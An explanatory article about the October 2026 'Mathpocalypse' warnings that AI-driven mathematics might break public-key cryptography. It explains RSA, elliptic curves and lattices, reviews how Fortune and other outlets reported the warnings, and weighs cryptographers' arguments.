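# The "Mathpocalypse" warnings about AI and public-key cryptography, October 2026

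## Public-key cryptography and what OpenAI published on 6 October 2026

Public-key cryptography protects data with pairs of keys, of which the owner publishes one and keeps the other secret. Web browsers, banking apps, software updates and cryptocurrency wallets all depend on it. Its security relies on a handful of mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a practical amount of time. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published hundreds of new mathematical results produced by an unreleased AI model. Within days cryptographers, blockchain researchers and financial commentators were warning that such a system might also find a practical way to solve the problems that public-key cryptography relies on. The business magazine Fortune reported the alarm on 12 October under the name "Mathpocalypse". Other specialists answered that no existing system had become weaker.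 The release contained no attack on the signatures that protect cryptocurrency wallets.

### What the two keys do

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, in person or by courier. Public-key cryptography removed that step. A user's software generates a public key and a private key that are mathematically linked, but working out the private key from the public one should take too long to be practical.

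The key pair can be used for encryption and for signing. To encrypt a message, the sender uses the recipient's public key, and only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. In everyday web traffic, the browser and server use public-key cryptography only at the start of a connection, to agree on a fresh secret key. A faster conventional cipher then encrypts the data with that key. To sign a message or payment, the owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature, a value sent along with it that anyone can check against the public key. The signature shows that the holder of the private key approved exactly this message, but it doesn't hide the contents. A Bitcoin payment, for instance, is a public record made valid by its signature.

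An attacker who could derive private keys from public ones could read encrypted data, including traffic recorded and stored years ago. The attacker could also forge digital signatures, making a fake software update appear to come from its maker or spending coins without their owner's approval.

### A problem that is easy in one direction

Multiplying 61 by 53 takes a few seconds on paper and gives 3,233. To find the two factors starting from 3,233, someone could try the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and would reach 53 on the sixteenth attempt. That is still quick, but as the numbers grow, factoring becomes enormously slower than multiplying.

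RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised in 1977, uses this gap to make a key pair. With the toy numbers above, the public key could be 3,233 together with the exponent 17. To encrypt the number 65, a sender raises it to the 17th power, divides by 3,233 and keeps the remainder, which is 2,790. The owner decrypts this with the private key, 413, by raising 2,790 to the power 413 and again keeping the remainder on division by 3,233, which is 65. To find the private key, the owner subtracts one from each factor, 61 and 53, and takes the smallest number that both 60 and 52 divide, which is 780. The owner then finds a number that, multiplied by 17, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 780. The number 413 works because 17 times 413 is 7,021, and this property makes decryption undo encryption. The calculation takes a minute for anyone who knows 61 and 53, but someone who knows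 only the public key has, in effect, to factor 3,233 first.

The same keys can also sign messages. The owner raises 65 to the power 413 and gets the remainder 588. Anyone can then check the signature by raising 588 to the 17th power, which gives the remainder 65 again.

Real RSA keys commonly use a 617-digit product. Trying primes one by one would be hopeless at that size, but mathematicians have far better methods, and those methods have improved. In 1977 Scientific American printed a 129-digit number as a challenge, with Rivest's estimate that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. Such estimates depend on the best method known at the time. Volunteers with networked computers factored the number in 1994, helped by faster machines and better algorithms.

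### Curves, lattices and hash functions

Most cryptocurrency wallets use elliptic curves instead of RSA. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 7, which Bitcoin uses, with all arithmetic done in remainders after division by a very large fixed prime. A simple rule combines any two points on the curve into another point. A wallet starts from a standard public point and combines it with itself a secret number of times. Repeated doubling makes this fast, even though the secret number can be 78 digits long. The resulting point is the public key, and the secret number is the private key. Finding the private key from the public key is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. The Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which protects most Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets, relies on this problem being hard. The known attacks are less effective than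 those for factoring, so elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys of the same strength.

Lattice cryptography is newer. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of floor tiles but in hundreds of dimensions. To break the system, an attacker would have to find a grid point unusually close to the origin or to another given point. The public key describes the grid in a way that makes such a point hard to find, with small random errors mixed in. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted two lattice systems as standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signing.

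Hash functions have no keys. They turn data of any length into a short fixed-length value, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Their designers try to scramble the data so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a given output except by guessing. Signature software also relies on this, because it signs the hash of a message instead of the message itself. Hash functions have much less algebraic structure to exploit than factoring, curves or lattices do, so cryptographers tend to trust them more.

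### Why anyone believes the problems are hard

Nobody has proved that factoring, the discrete logarithm problem or the lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers call the belief that such a problem is hard a hardness assumption. A proof that factoring has no fast method would also settle the open question of P versus NP, because it would show that some problems have answers a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. But even if P and NP differ, factoring could still turn out to be easy.

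The case for trusting these systems rests on the failure of past attempts to break them. Cryptographers have had reason to attack factoring since 1977 and elliptic curves since 1985, when Neal Koblitz and Victor Miller proposed them for this use. Work on building cryptography from lattices dates from the 1990s. The strength of this evidence depends on who tried and how long they spent. Another ten years of failure by the same few hundred specialists would add a little to it. Failure by a new and very capable AI would add more, while success would show that the system it broke was insecure. This is roughly why a burst of AI mathematics unsettled cryptographers, even though little of it concerned their field.

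A theoretical weakening lowers confidence in a cryptographic system without threatening the key sizes in use, while a practical break is an attack that works on those sizes with a feasible amount of computation. SHA-1, an older hash function, went through both. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed that finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 output would take much less work than its designers intended, though still more than anyone could then manage. Users had twelve years to move to another hash function before researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced an actual pair in 2017.

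SIKE's users had no such warning. SIKE was a candidate for standardisation that used elliptic curves differently from ECDSA, and specialists had studied its underlying idea for about a decade without finding a serious flaw. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru recovered the keys of its smallest version in about an hour on one processor core, using a 1997 theorem that was not written for cryptography.

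A classical attack, which needs only ordinary computers, broke SIKE. For thirty years most public worry had been about quantum computers. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor numbers and solve discrete logarithms quickly, which would break both RSA and ECDSA. "Q-day" is the day when such a machine can break widely used public-key systems. Lattice systems are the main form of post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and aims to withstand quantum ones.

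The warnings of October 2026 were mainly about classical attacks, so preparations for Q-day only partly address them. Q-day depends on advances in quantum hardware, which outsiders can follow to some degree. A classical attack requires a new idea rather than new hardware, and whoever had the idea could run the attack the same day on rented computers. Moving to lattice-based cryptography is not a complete answer either, because the new standards rest on hardness assumptions of their own, and a classical attack has already broken SIKE, another post-quantum design.

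### The Navier–Stokes proof of September

OpenAI's October release followed a single, much more expensive result. On 8 September the company announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that an internal system had settled a roughly 90-year-old question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof establishes that a smooth flow in three dimensions can, in finite time, develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million.

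The scale of the effort drew as much attention as the theorem. OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 autonomous agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). An agent here is a running copy of an AI model that pursues a task over many steps without a person guiding each one. The agents reached their proof about 88 hours after the first one started. A second model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes alone. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the text the agents generated across all the problems they tried would have cost about $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.

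A dispute over credit followed immediately. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI tools from both companies. OpenAI said it began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Willison compared this to computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone else's agents to find it. If he is right, a rumour that somebody had broken a cryptographic system might soon lead others to break it too.

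### The release of 6 October

The 10,000 agents are part of the reason people spoke of "agents" when they discussed cryptography in October. But OpenAI said that most of the October results came from giving a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). The only figure for effort in OpenAI's short announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, is that the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

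OpenAI put the papers in a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents. The repository held 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). So about one problem in eleven led to published work.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the repository during its first four days and describe its contents in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of them. Most of the results were general proofs, while 78 were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by searching. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a rate that Leech and colleagues consider normal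 for work at the frontier.

They also put the cost of an average result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 problems together would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than Willison's figure for September. The low success rate would then be less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker could afford many failures. This does not show that the same approach would work on a cryptographic problem. Some problems in the set were presumably solved because few people had ever tried hard to solve them, whereas many people have worked hard on factoring.

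#### The zeros of the zeta function

The result that stood out concerns the Riemann zeta function, a formula whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years, places all of them on the centre line at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. A 199-page paper in the release proves that no zero lies to the right of 7/8. Symmetry also rules out zeros in the matching eighth on the left, so a quarter of the strip is free of them.

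The number of primes below x is now known to differ from the standard prediction by at most about x^(7/8). For primes of up to 80 digits, that allows an error of around 10⁷⁰, while the full Riemann hypothesis would allow around 10⁴⁰. But Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University explained in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most of what mathematicians wanted from the full hypothesis already follows from the weaker version.

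On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis working with Claude, Anthropic's model, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, the volunteers and developers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof.

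RSA's use of primes is not in itself a reason to find the October zeta result alarming. Theorems about the zeta function describe how primes are distributed overall, while breaking an RSA key means finding two particular primes from their product. Any factoring method that works only if the hypothesis is true would also have worked before the proof, and anyone could have tried it. Leech and colleagues rated the result's practical use as "none", since it removes randomness from some algorithms whose randomized versions are already fast.

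How the proof was found may matter more for cryptography than what it proves. Number theorists had expected any such advance to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, whose own techniques the proof draws on, described it to Quanta Magazine as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". SIKE was also broken when somebody connected it with mathematics published years earlier. Two cases are weak evidence about elliptic curves or lattices, but they make it harder to assume that known mathematics will produce no more surprises.

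#### Equations, fractions and elliptic curves

Another paper in the release, 62 pages long, is about whether computers can decide if an equation has a solution. The equation y² = x³ − 2, for example, has a solution in whole numbers, x = 3 and y = 5. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method to tell, for any equation of this broad type, whether it has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists. The same question about solutions in fractions remained open, and the paper's answer is also that no algorithm can decide every case. Its argument builds on two other results from the release, one of them about elliptic curves.

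The release also includes advances on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, another Millennium problem, as Melissa Lee noted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The conjecture concerns how many solutions in fractions an elliptic curve has. ECDSA uses elliptic curves over a finite set of remainders, and its security depends on how hard it is to recover a secret multiplier, which is a different question. The two subjects share a good deal of theory, so cryptographers have reason to read such papers closely, but progress on the conjecture is not progress toward recovering a wallet's secret key.

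### How mathematicians took it

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that the zeta result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", the discipline's best-known prize. Others objected to the form of the release. A senior colleague of Lee's looked up one of his favourite problems and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have binned the paper because he could not follow it. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. TechSpot reported that an independent advisory group, whose publication guidelines OpenAI said it had drawn on, also asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying it needs to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences.

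The company said it was working to release the model responsibly. In the meantime, it published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the results. Cryptographers could not test the model on cryptographic problems themselves.

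## How Fortune and later reports presented the warnings

The first reports presented the October release as mathematics news. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* (2026) reported on 7 October that OpenAI had published findings on more than 300 problems and had tried to "win back the world of math" a month after its Navier–Stokes proof. On the same day, The Economist wrote that the day of the release might prove "one of the most consequential days in the history of mathematics".

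Encryption came into the news through cryptocurrency. On the same day, Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports the Ethereum network, warned on X that AI might break the signatures protecting wallets. He urged people to prepare for "bunker mode", his name for moving coins to fresh addresses whose public keys nobody has seen. *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026) reported the warning a day later on Protos, a cryptocurrency news site. By 10 October it had reached Chinese readers through FintecDaily's *OpenAI数学突破震惊币圈* (2026). Fortune covered it on Monday 12 October in *A 'Mathpocalypse' is freaking out cyber and finance experts* (Roberts, 2026), which added a quotation from a cryptographer and the name "Mathpocalypse".

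### Where the name came from

Roberts writes that The Economist had proclaimed the release "judgment day for mathematics" and that others "simply dubbed" it the Mathpocalypse. He didn't coin the word, which was at least three days old by then. On Friday 9 October, Will Barker's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), an article for The Week, used the British form and linked to a Sky News report with "mathpocalypse" in its web address. Sky News is therefore the earliest known user of the word, though someone on social media may well have used it first.

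Barker wrote about the future of mathematicians, asking whether AI had made maths pointless and whether any human-led mathematics would remain in 50 years. He cited a Sky News report in which Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, likened mathematicians to a hunter-gatherer who has spent his life learning to survive in a rainforest and then sees a resort hotel go up next to him. He also quoted Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, who found the situation "heartbreaking" because mathematicians value problems for the journey more than for the answer. The Quanta article he linked to is dated 5 October, the day before the release, although he presented her remark as a reaction to it.

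The name "Mathpocalypse" referred to a professional and cultural worry before Roberts applied it to a security one. Both worries have the same cause, but mathematics could lose much of its human purpose while every cryptographic system stayed secure, and an unexpected attack could break one of those systems without changing how most mathematicians work.

In his opening paragraph, Roberts introduces the release as a cybersecurity threat, cites The Economist's "judgment day" in support, and adds that "this isn't just idle media chatter" before turning to his cryptographer. The phrase he quotes appears to be about mathematics, but a reader would naturally assume that The Economist was alarmed about encryption.

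### The argument in Fortune

Roberts, Fortune's finance and crypto editor, wrote the article for Fortune Crypto, the magazine's cryptocurrency newsletter. This probably explains why so much of it is about Bitcoin and Ethereum, even though its subject is the encryption everyone uses. The general argument comes early and is more careful than the headline.

He begins by saying that the papers do not describe "a scary new way to hack global computers", and that they will not bring Q-day closer, contrary to "some reports", which he does not name. Both claims are correct, since the release contained no such attack and Q-day depends on quantum hardware, which new theorems do not provide.

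Roberts is concerned about the ability that produced the papers. If an AI can solve hundreds of problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades, it may also be able to find flaws in the algorithms that protect bank passwords and email. Cryptographers have long regarded these algorithms as sound, and Roberts accepts that they "may hold up for years to come". But if they do have flaws, he thinks it is only "a matter of time" until somebody finds them with AI.

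AI that can solve these problems could plausibly find cryptographic flaws too, but the number of papers does little to support that inference. "Hundreds" is accurate, since OpenAI classed about 234 of the problems as fully solved, but some of those had probably attracted far less effort than factoring or the elliptic-curve problem. The few famous results support Roberts's argument better, especially the one on the zeta function, where specialists had been stuck for a very long time and the AI succeeded with known techniques.

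The weakest part of Roberts's argument is "a matter of time". A fast factoring method might exist but be so hard to find that no AI discovers it this century. Roberts gives no timescale, so his conclusion fits a break next spring or one in 2090, and it is difficult to say what evidence would count against it. Twelve years passed between SHA-1's first serious weakness and its actual break, which suggests that flaws can be a matter of degree, but Roberts writes as if they were simply present or absent. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, they too distinguished this from an immediate threat to the public.

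Govind Pimpale had already made much the same argument on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers. He pointed to recent AI results, including a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions by Anthropic's Claude Fable, and argued that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. The October release gave this argument many more examples, but it still lacked a case of AI making progress on one of the cryptographic problems themselves.

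Roberts closes with reasons for calm, of uneven strength. He finds it encouraging that the news caused "barely a ripple in the market", and concludes that crypto and financial leaders have at least some time. But traders had no special knowledge of whether an attack existed. Roberts also suggests earlier in the article that a competent thief would steal quietly to avoid destroying the value of the coins, in which case prices would stay steady whether or not somebody had an attack.

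Roberts's other reason is "Against Cryptographic Doomerism", an essay by Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly. Qureshi put the chance that "everything is totally fine" at 95%, but still wanted blockchains to improve their governance and, for now, to put speed ahead of strict decentralisation. The figure is one investor's judgement, and a 5% chance of serious trouble would justify a good deal of preparation. According to Roberts, Qureshi also wants a signature system that would "leave a clunky copy of everyone's transactions". It is unclear how this would be a safeguard, because a blockchain already keeps a copy of every transaction. Roberts admits he has no idea whether the proposal would work.

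He tells readers that the danger is separate from Q-day but does not mention post-quantum cryptography, so they do not learn that standards bodies have already approved replacements for RSA and elliptic curves. An attack on elliptic curves would not automatically work against the replacements.

### Missing names and the word "encryption"

Roberts attributes the most alarming sentence in the article, "We might lose public key cryptography", to "a prominent cybersecurity expert at Johns Hopkins". The expert is Matthew Green, a cryptographer at the university. The quotation leaves out his "I think", which makes the statement slightly firmer, though it keeps the "might". Leaving out his name matters more. Roberts links to OpenAI's repository, Drake's post and Qureshi's essay but not to the source of this quotation, so readers had neither a name nor a link to help them find Green's reasons.

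Roberts also leaves Drake unnamed, calling him "one Bitcoin researcher". The link leads to Drake's X account, and Wise and FintecDaily had correctly connected him with Ethereum several days earlier. Bitcoin and Ethereum have separate developers and ways of agreeing on changes. Readers relying on Fortune's description would have thought the call for bunker mode came from within the Bitcoin community, where it would have carried different weight.

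Roberts writes throughout about a threat to encryption, from "popular encryption algorithms" near the beginning to "our encryption systems" at the end. Drake was talking about ECDSA, which is used for digital signatures, not encryption. Roberts gives its full name, Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, but does not mention the difference.

Forged signatures put coins at risk, but owners can move their coins to a new address before an attack. Broken encryption exposes messages, and nobody can recall traffic that an eavesdropper has already stored.

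In Roberts's defence, Green's sentence covers all public-key cryptography, including encryption. The elliptic-curve problem behind ECDSA is also closely related to the problems behind the key agreement that browsers use, so a general method for solving it would probably threaten both. But that claim goes beyond Drake's warning, which was about wallets.

In its headline, Fortune says that "cyber and finance experts" are "freaking out". The experts cited in the article are one academic cryptographer and several people who work in or comment on cryptocurrency, one of whom thinks things are 95% likely to be fine. Roberts quotes no banker, payments company or financial regulator, and he appears to have interviewed nobody for the piece. He drew on posts, an essay and a broadcast by the technology talk show TBPN. This is normal for a newsletter column, but it means that Fortune gave the warnings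 a wider audience and added an argument without adding new testimony.

### TechRadar, The Information and the drift in Drake's warning

TechRadar used the name about eight hours after Fortune. According to the headline of Christian Cawley's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* (2026), experts expected "huge issues in the long run" from AI's solving of famous problems, a much longer horizon than the months Drake had mentioned. The headline does not specify whether the issues concern encryption or the future of mathematicians, and by that Monday evening "mathpocalypse" could have meant either.

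The Information's newsletter *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*, which dates the release to "last Tuesday", shifted the focus from cryptocurrency back to cryptographers. It reported that some of the world's leading specialists were concerned about what AI's continued advances in mathematics could find. The emphasis on continued advances matches Roberts's point that the October papers were not themselves the danger. The Information indexed the piece under Johns Hopkins University, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman. Diffie and Hellman, who introduced the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, do not appear in Fortune's article, which suggests that The Information went beyond the posts Roberts used.

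Drake's warning changed the most as outlets repeated it. Robert Stone's explainer for the small outlet DeFi Market Journal, *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (2026), quotes enough of Drake's wording to check the other versions against it.

| Report | How it identifies Drake | What might break | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise, 8 October | Ethereum Foundation researcher | Elliptic-curve cryptography | Within "months", as a prediction |
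| FintecDaily, 10 October | Ethereum researcher | ECDSA | Months rather than years, in the worst case |
| Roberts, 12 October | "One Bitcoin researcher" | ECDSA | Possibly "soon" |
| Stone, 24 October | Ethereum Foundation researcher | The mathematics protecting Bitcoin and Ethereum wallets | "In the worst case in months not years" |

The summary attached to Wise's report differs most from what Drake wrote. Drake asked people to "brace for the possibility" of a break and gave months as the worst case. In the summary, he predicts that AI will break elliptic-curve cryptography within months. Drake's words don't show how likely he thought a break was, since a person can reasonably prepare for a worst case while thinking it unlikely.

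FintecDaily was more exact. It told readers that Drake was urging the industry to prepare, not reporting a confirmed vulnerability, and it explained that the feared shortcut would run on ordinary computers. It also distinguished a classical attack from Q-day more clearly than Fortune did, by asking in its headline whether a cryptographic crisis would arrive before the quantum era. But it dated the release to Wednesday instead of Tuesday, and it described recovering a private key from a public one as almost impossible in theory, which no one has proved.

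Fortune also reported Drake's advice imprecisely. Roberts wrote that Drake told holders to move their funds to "secret new addresses", but the addresses don't need to be secret, and they appear on the blockchain as soon as coins arrive. Certain types of Bitcoin address hide the public key behind a hash until the owner first spends from them. A holder who followed Roberts's wording might keep an address private but keep spending from it, which would expose the key. FintecDaily explained this correctly and added that Drake wanted a gradual move, with large professional holders going first.

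Stone restored most of the omitted details. He explained that ECDSA proves ownership and is separate from the hash function used in Bitcoin mining, and he included other specialists' objections to Drake's warning. But even his article carries a one-line summary stating that AI "could break crypto wallet math within months", without mentioning that this was the worst case. He also quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who went much further than Drake on a podcast that month, saying of Bitcoin, "I think eventually it gets hacked and then it goes to zero." When Stone's article appeared on 24 October, nobody had shown a working attack.

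## The cryptographers' warning that public-key cryptography could be lost

On 7 October, the day after OpenAI's release, Matthew Green wrote, "I think we might lose public key cryptography," a sentence Roberts later quoted without naming him. Justin Drake's warning that day was about wallet signatures, while Green's covered all public-key systems, including the lattice systems meant to replace RSA and elliptic curves. Green did not say that anyone had an attack, and he gave no date. His warning did not cover hash functions or conventional ciphers, which do not use key pairs.

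He had explained his reasons ten weeks earlier in a blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). The day before that post, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had announced two attacks from Claude Mythos Preview, then an unreleased model. Neither affected a system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the cipher that encrypts most of the world's data.

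Green explained that public-key cryptography needs a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse, and a "trapdoor", secret knowledge that makes reversing it easy for the owner of the key. In the RSA example with 3,233, the trapdoor is knowing 61 and 53. People have found only a handful of problems that allow this. Green listed discrete logarithms, RSA, lattices and a group of problems about error-correcting codes. He thought too few people had studied them, RSA included, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remained. He was least sure of lattices and codes, which he called novel, although the oldest code-based system dates from 1978.

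Before October, Green had also bet against lattices. He bet the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda that mathematicians would break ML-KEM-768, the middle-strength version of the lattice standard, before anyone broke X25519, an elliptic-curve method that browsers commonly use to agree on keys. Valsorda bet that a quantum computer would break X25519 first. According to daily.dev, the main stake is a $5,000 donation and the deadline is the end of 2040. Hall, in *The 2040 Cryptography Wager*, put $1,000 on Valsorda's side. The bet shows that Green trusts the lattice system less, but he may not expect either system to be broken soon.

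His July post was fairly cheerful about this. The world was already moving from the old public-key systems to new ones, so he could not think of a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses. It would expose bad candidates such as HAWK before anyone depended on them, and those that survived would deserve more trust. He made an exception for the case where AI undermined all the hard problems together, which is the case the October sentence describes. One short post is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, but his July post had left open the possibility that he would. In it he compared working with the models to wading in a pond where the bottom suddenly drops away. He could feel the drop-off moving outwards, and he saw no evidence of a ceiling on what the models could eventually do.

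It is unclear how many other academic cryptographers shared the fear. The summary of the article in The Information names none of the worried specialists. Its index terms include Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, but that is no evidence that either man was worried. Scott Aaronson was more guarded than Green about the October papers. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote on 9 October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them, but had no doubt that people who understood the new ideas would eventually put some of them to practical use.

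### The argument from unproven assumptions

Govind Pimpale had made the fuller public case a month before the release, in his AI Frontiers article. He wrote that most famous open problems have little to do with daily life, so even the Navier–Stokes proof would change very little outside mathematics. The exception he singled out was the unanswered question of whether two strangers can share a secret over a public channel without leaving eavesdroppers an efficient way to read it. He was treating the security of public-key encryption as an open problem like the ones AI had been solving all summer.

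A proof that public-key encryption is secure would also settle P versus NP, which mathematicians have no promising way to do. Proving that a particular system is insecure takes only one fast algorithm that breaks it. If AI does give a clear answer about RSA or elliptic curves in the next few years, it is therefore more likely to show that they are insecure than that they are secure.

Green and Pimpale argue that specialists' failure to solve these problems is weaker evidence of the problems' difficulty than it used to be. Nobody has proved that any of them is hard. People trust them because capable specialists have tried to solve them and failed, but AI has now solved other problems on which capable specialists had failed for decades.

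Some invented numbers show how much the last step could matter. Suppose a bank's security chief starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a practical attack on some system exists. If the specialists would have found such an attack 95% of the time, their failure to find one lowers the chance to about 1%. If they would have found it only half the time, the chance falls only to about 11%. The system and the history of attempts on it are the same in both cases, and only the security chief's opinion of the specialists' thoroughness differs. Green's warning is therefore compatible with the cryptographer Yehuda Lindell's reply that nothing has been weakened.

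The same arithmetic can restore confidence. If an AI that would find nine in ten existing attacks makes a serious attempt and fails, the 11% drops back to about 1%. Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at MIT and one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued in December that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

But a failed attempt reassures the public only if they hear about it. Birch (2026) pointed out in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that cryptography was conspicuously absent from the October papers. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's model had tried to break cryptographic systems and failed, or whether nobody had asked it to.

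### How well the steps hold

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The second is a little too simple, because failed attempts are not the only reason to trust these systems. In *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, benwr (2026) agrees that there are essentially no proofs of hardness, but adds that there are informal reasons to expect some problems to stay hard for a long time. The evidence for elliptic curves is firmer. In 1997 Victor Shoup proved that any method that treats a curve's points as meaningless labels needs roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of points. For Bitcoin's curve that is about 10³⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform. A fast classical attack would have to exploit something specific to the curve. The theorem doesn't rule that out, but it does rule out a large class of other approaches, even for a very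 capable AI.

In August people could still reasonably dispute the third step. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on the security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It listed an attempt by Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis among the results that illustrated both their abilities and their limitations. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that three months later Levent Alpöge had a complete proof, which he had built with Claude over about 41 days.

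In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) had already described his "complicated mix of feelings" about a batch of OpenAI results that included one on a problem he had spent a couple of years on in graduate school.

These successes show AI's mathematical ability, but they don't show that an attack on public-key cryptography exists. Most number theorists already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof confirmed what they expected. A fast way to factor large numbers would overturn a belief that the whole field relies on, so the disproofs are better precedents than the proofs. Schneier's site mentions one from May, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim in geometry that many mathematicians had expected to be true. Claude Fable's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions is another. Such cases show that expert opinion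 can be wrong for a very long time, but they are a selected sample, and nobody keeps a list of the widely held beliefs that AI has tried and failed to overturn.

A closer precedent came at the end of November. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that an AI working for Anthropic had found an efficient quantum algorithm for the structured lattice problems behind the new standards, although the algorithm would be impractical even on a large quantum computer. Specialists had recommended those problems because they expected them to resist quantum computers. AI has also produced evidence that lattice problems are hard. The OpenAI batch that unsettled Yuen included a result on how hard it is to find even roughly the nearest point of a lattice. But such results show that the worst cases are hard, and the lattices in real cryptographic keys may be easier.

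Green examined the HAWK case most closely. The attack roughly halved the scheme's security in bits, reducing the work needed to break it to about the square root of what it had been. Doubling the key sizes would have restored the security but made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its whole appeal. Green was worried because the attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. According to Birch, HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and its designers withdrew it after confirming the finding.

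Two years is a short time compared with the 49 since RSA was invented. HAWK shows that specialists can miss an attack built from familiar parts while a scheme is new, but it is much weaker evidence that they have missed one on RSA.

Green also explained why AI might do better at attacking cryptography than at other research. Models produce many results that look right but are wrong, and human experts have to sort through them. This hardly matters for a full attack, because anyone can run the code to see whether it recovers the key. An attacker could discard thousands of bad ideas automatically and would not need to understand the one that worked.

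### Why ciphers and hash functions would probably survive

The AES result from July was far less impressive than the one on HAWK. The full cipher scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on the key size, and the attack applied to a version with seven. It modestly improved on work from 2013 and remained far from practical. Green had expected ciphers to hold up better than public-key schemes. He compared designing a cipher to dragging a tractor into quicksand and then burying it in cement. Designers can make the scrambling as messy as they like because both sides hold the same key and the cipher doesn't need a trapdoor.

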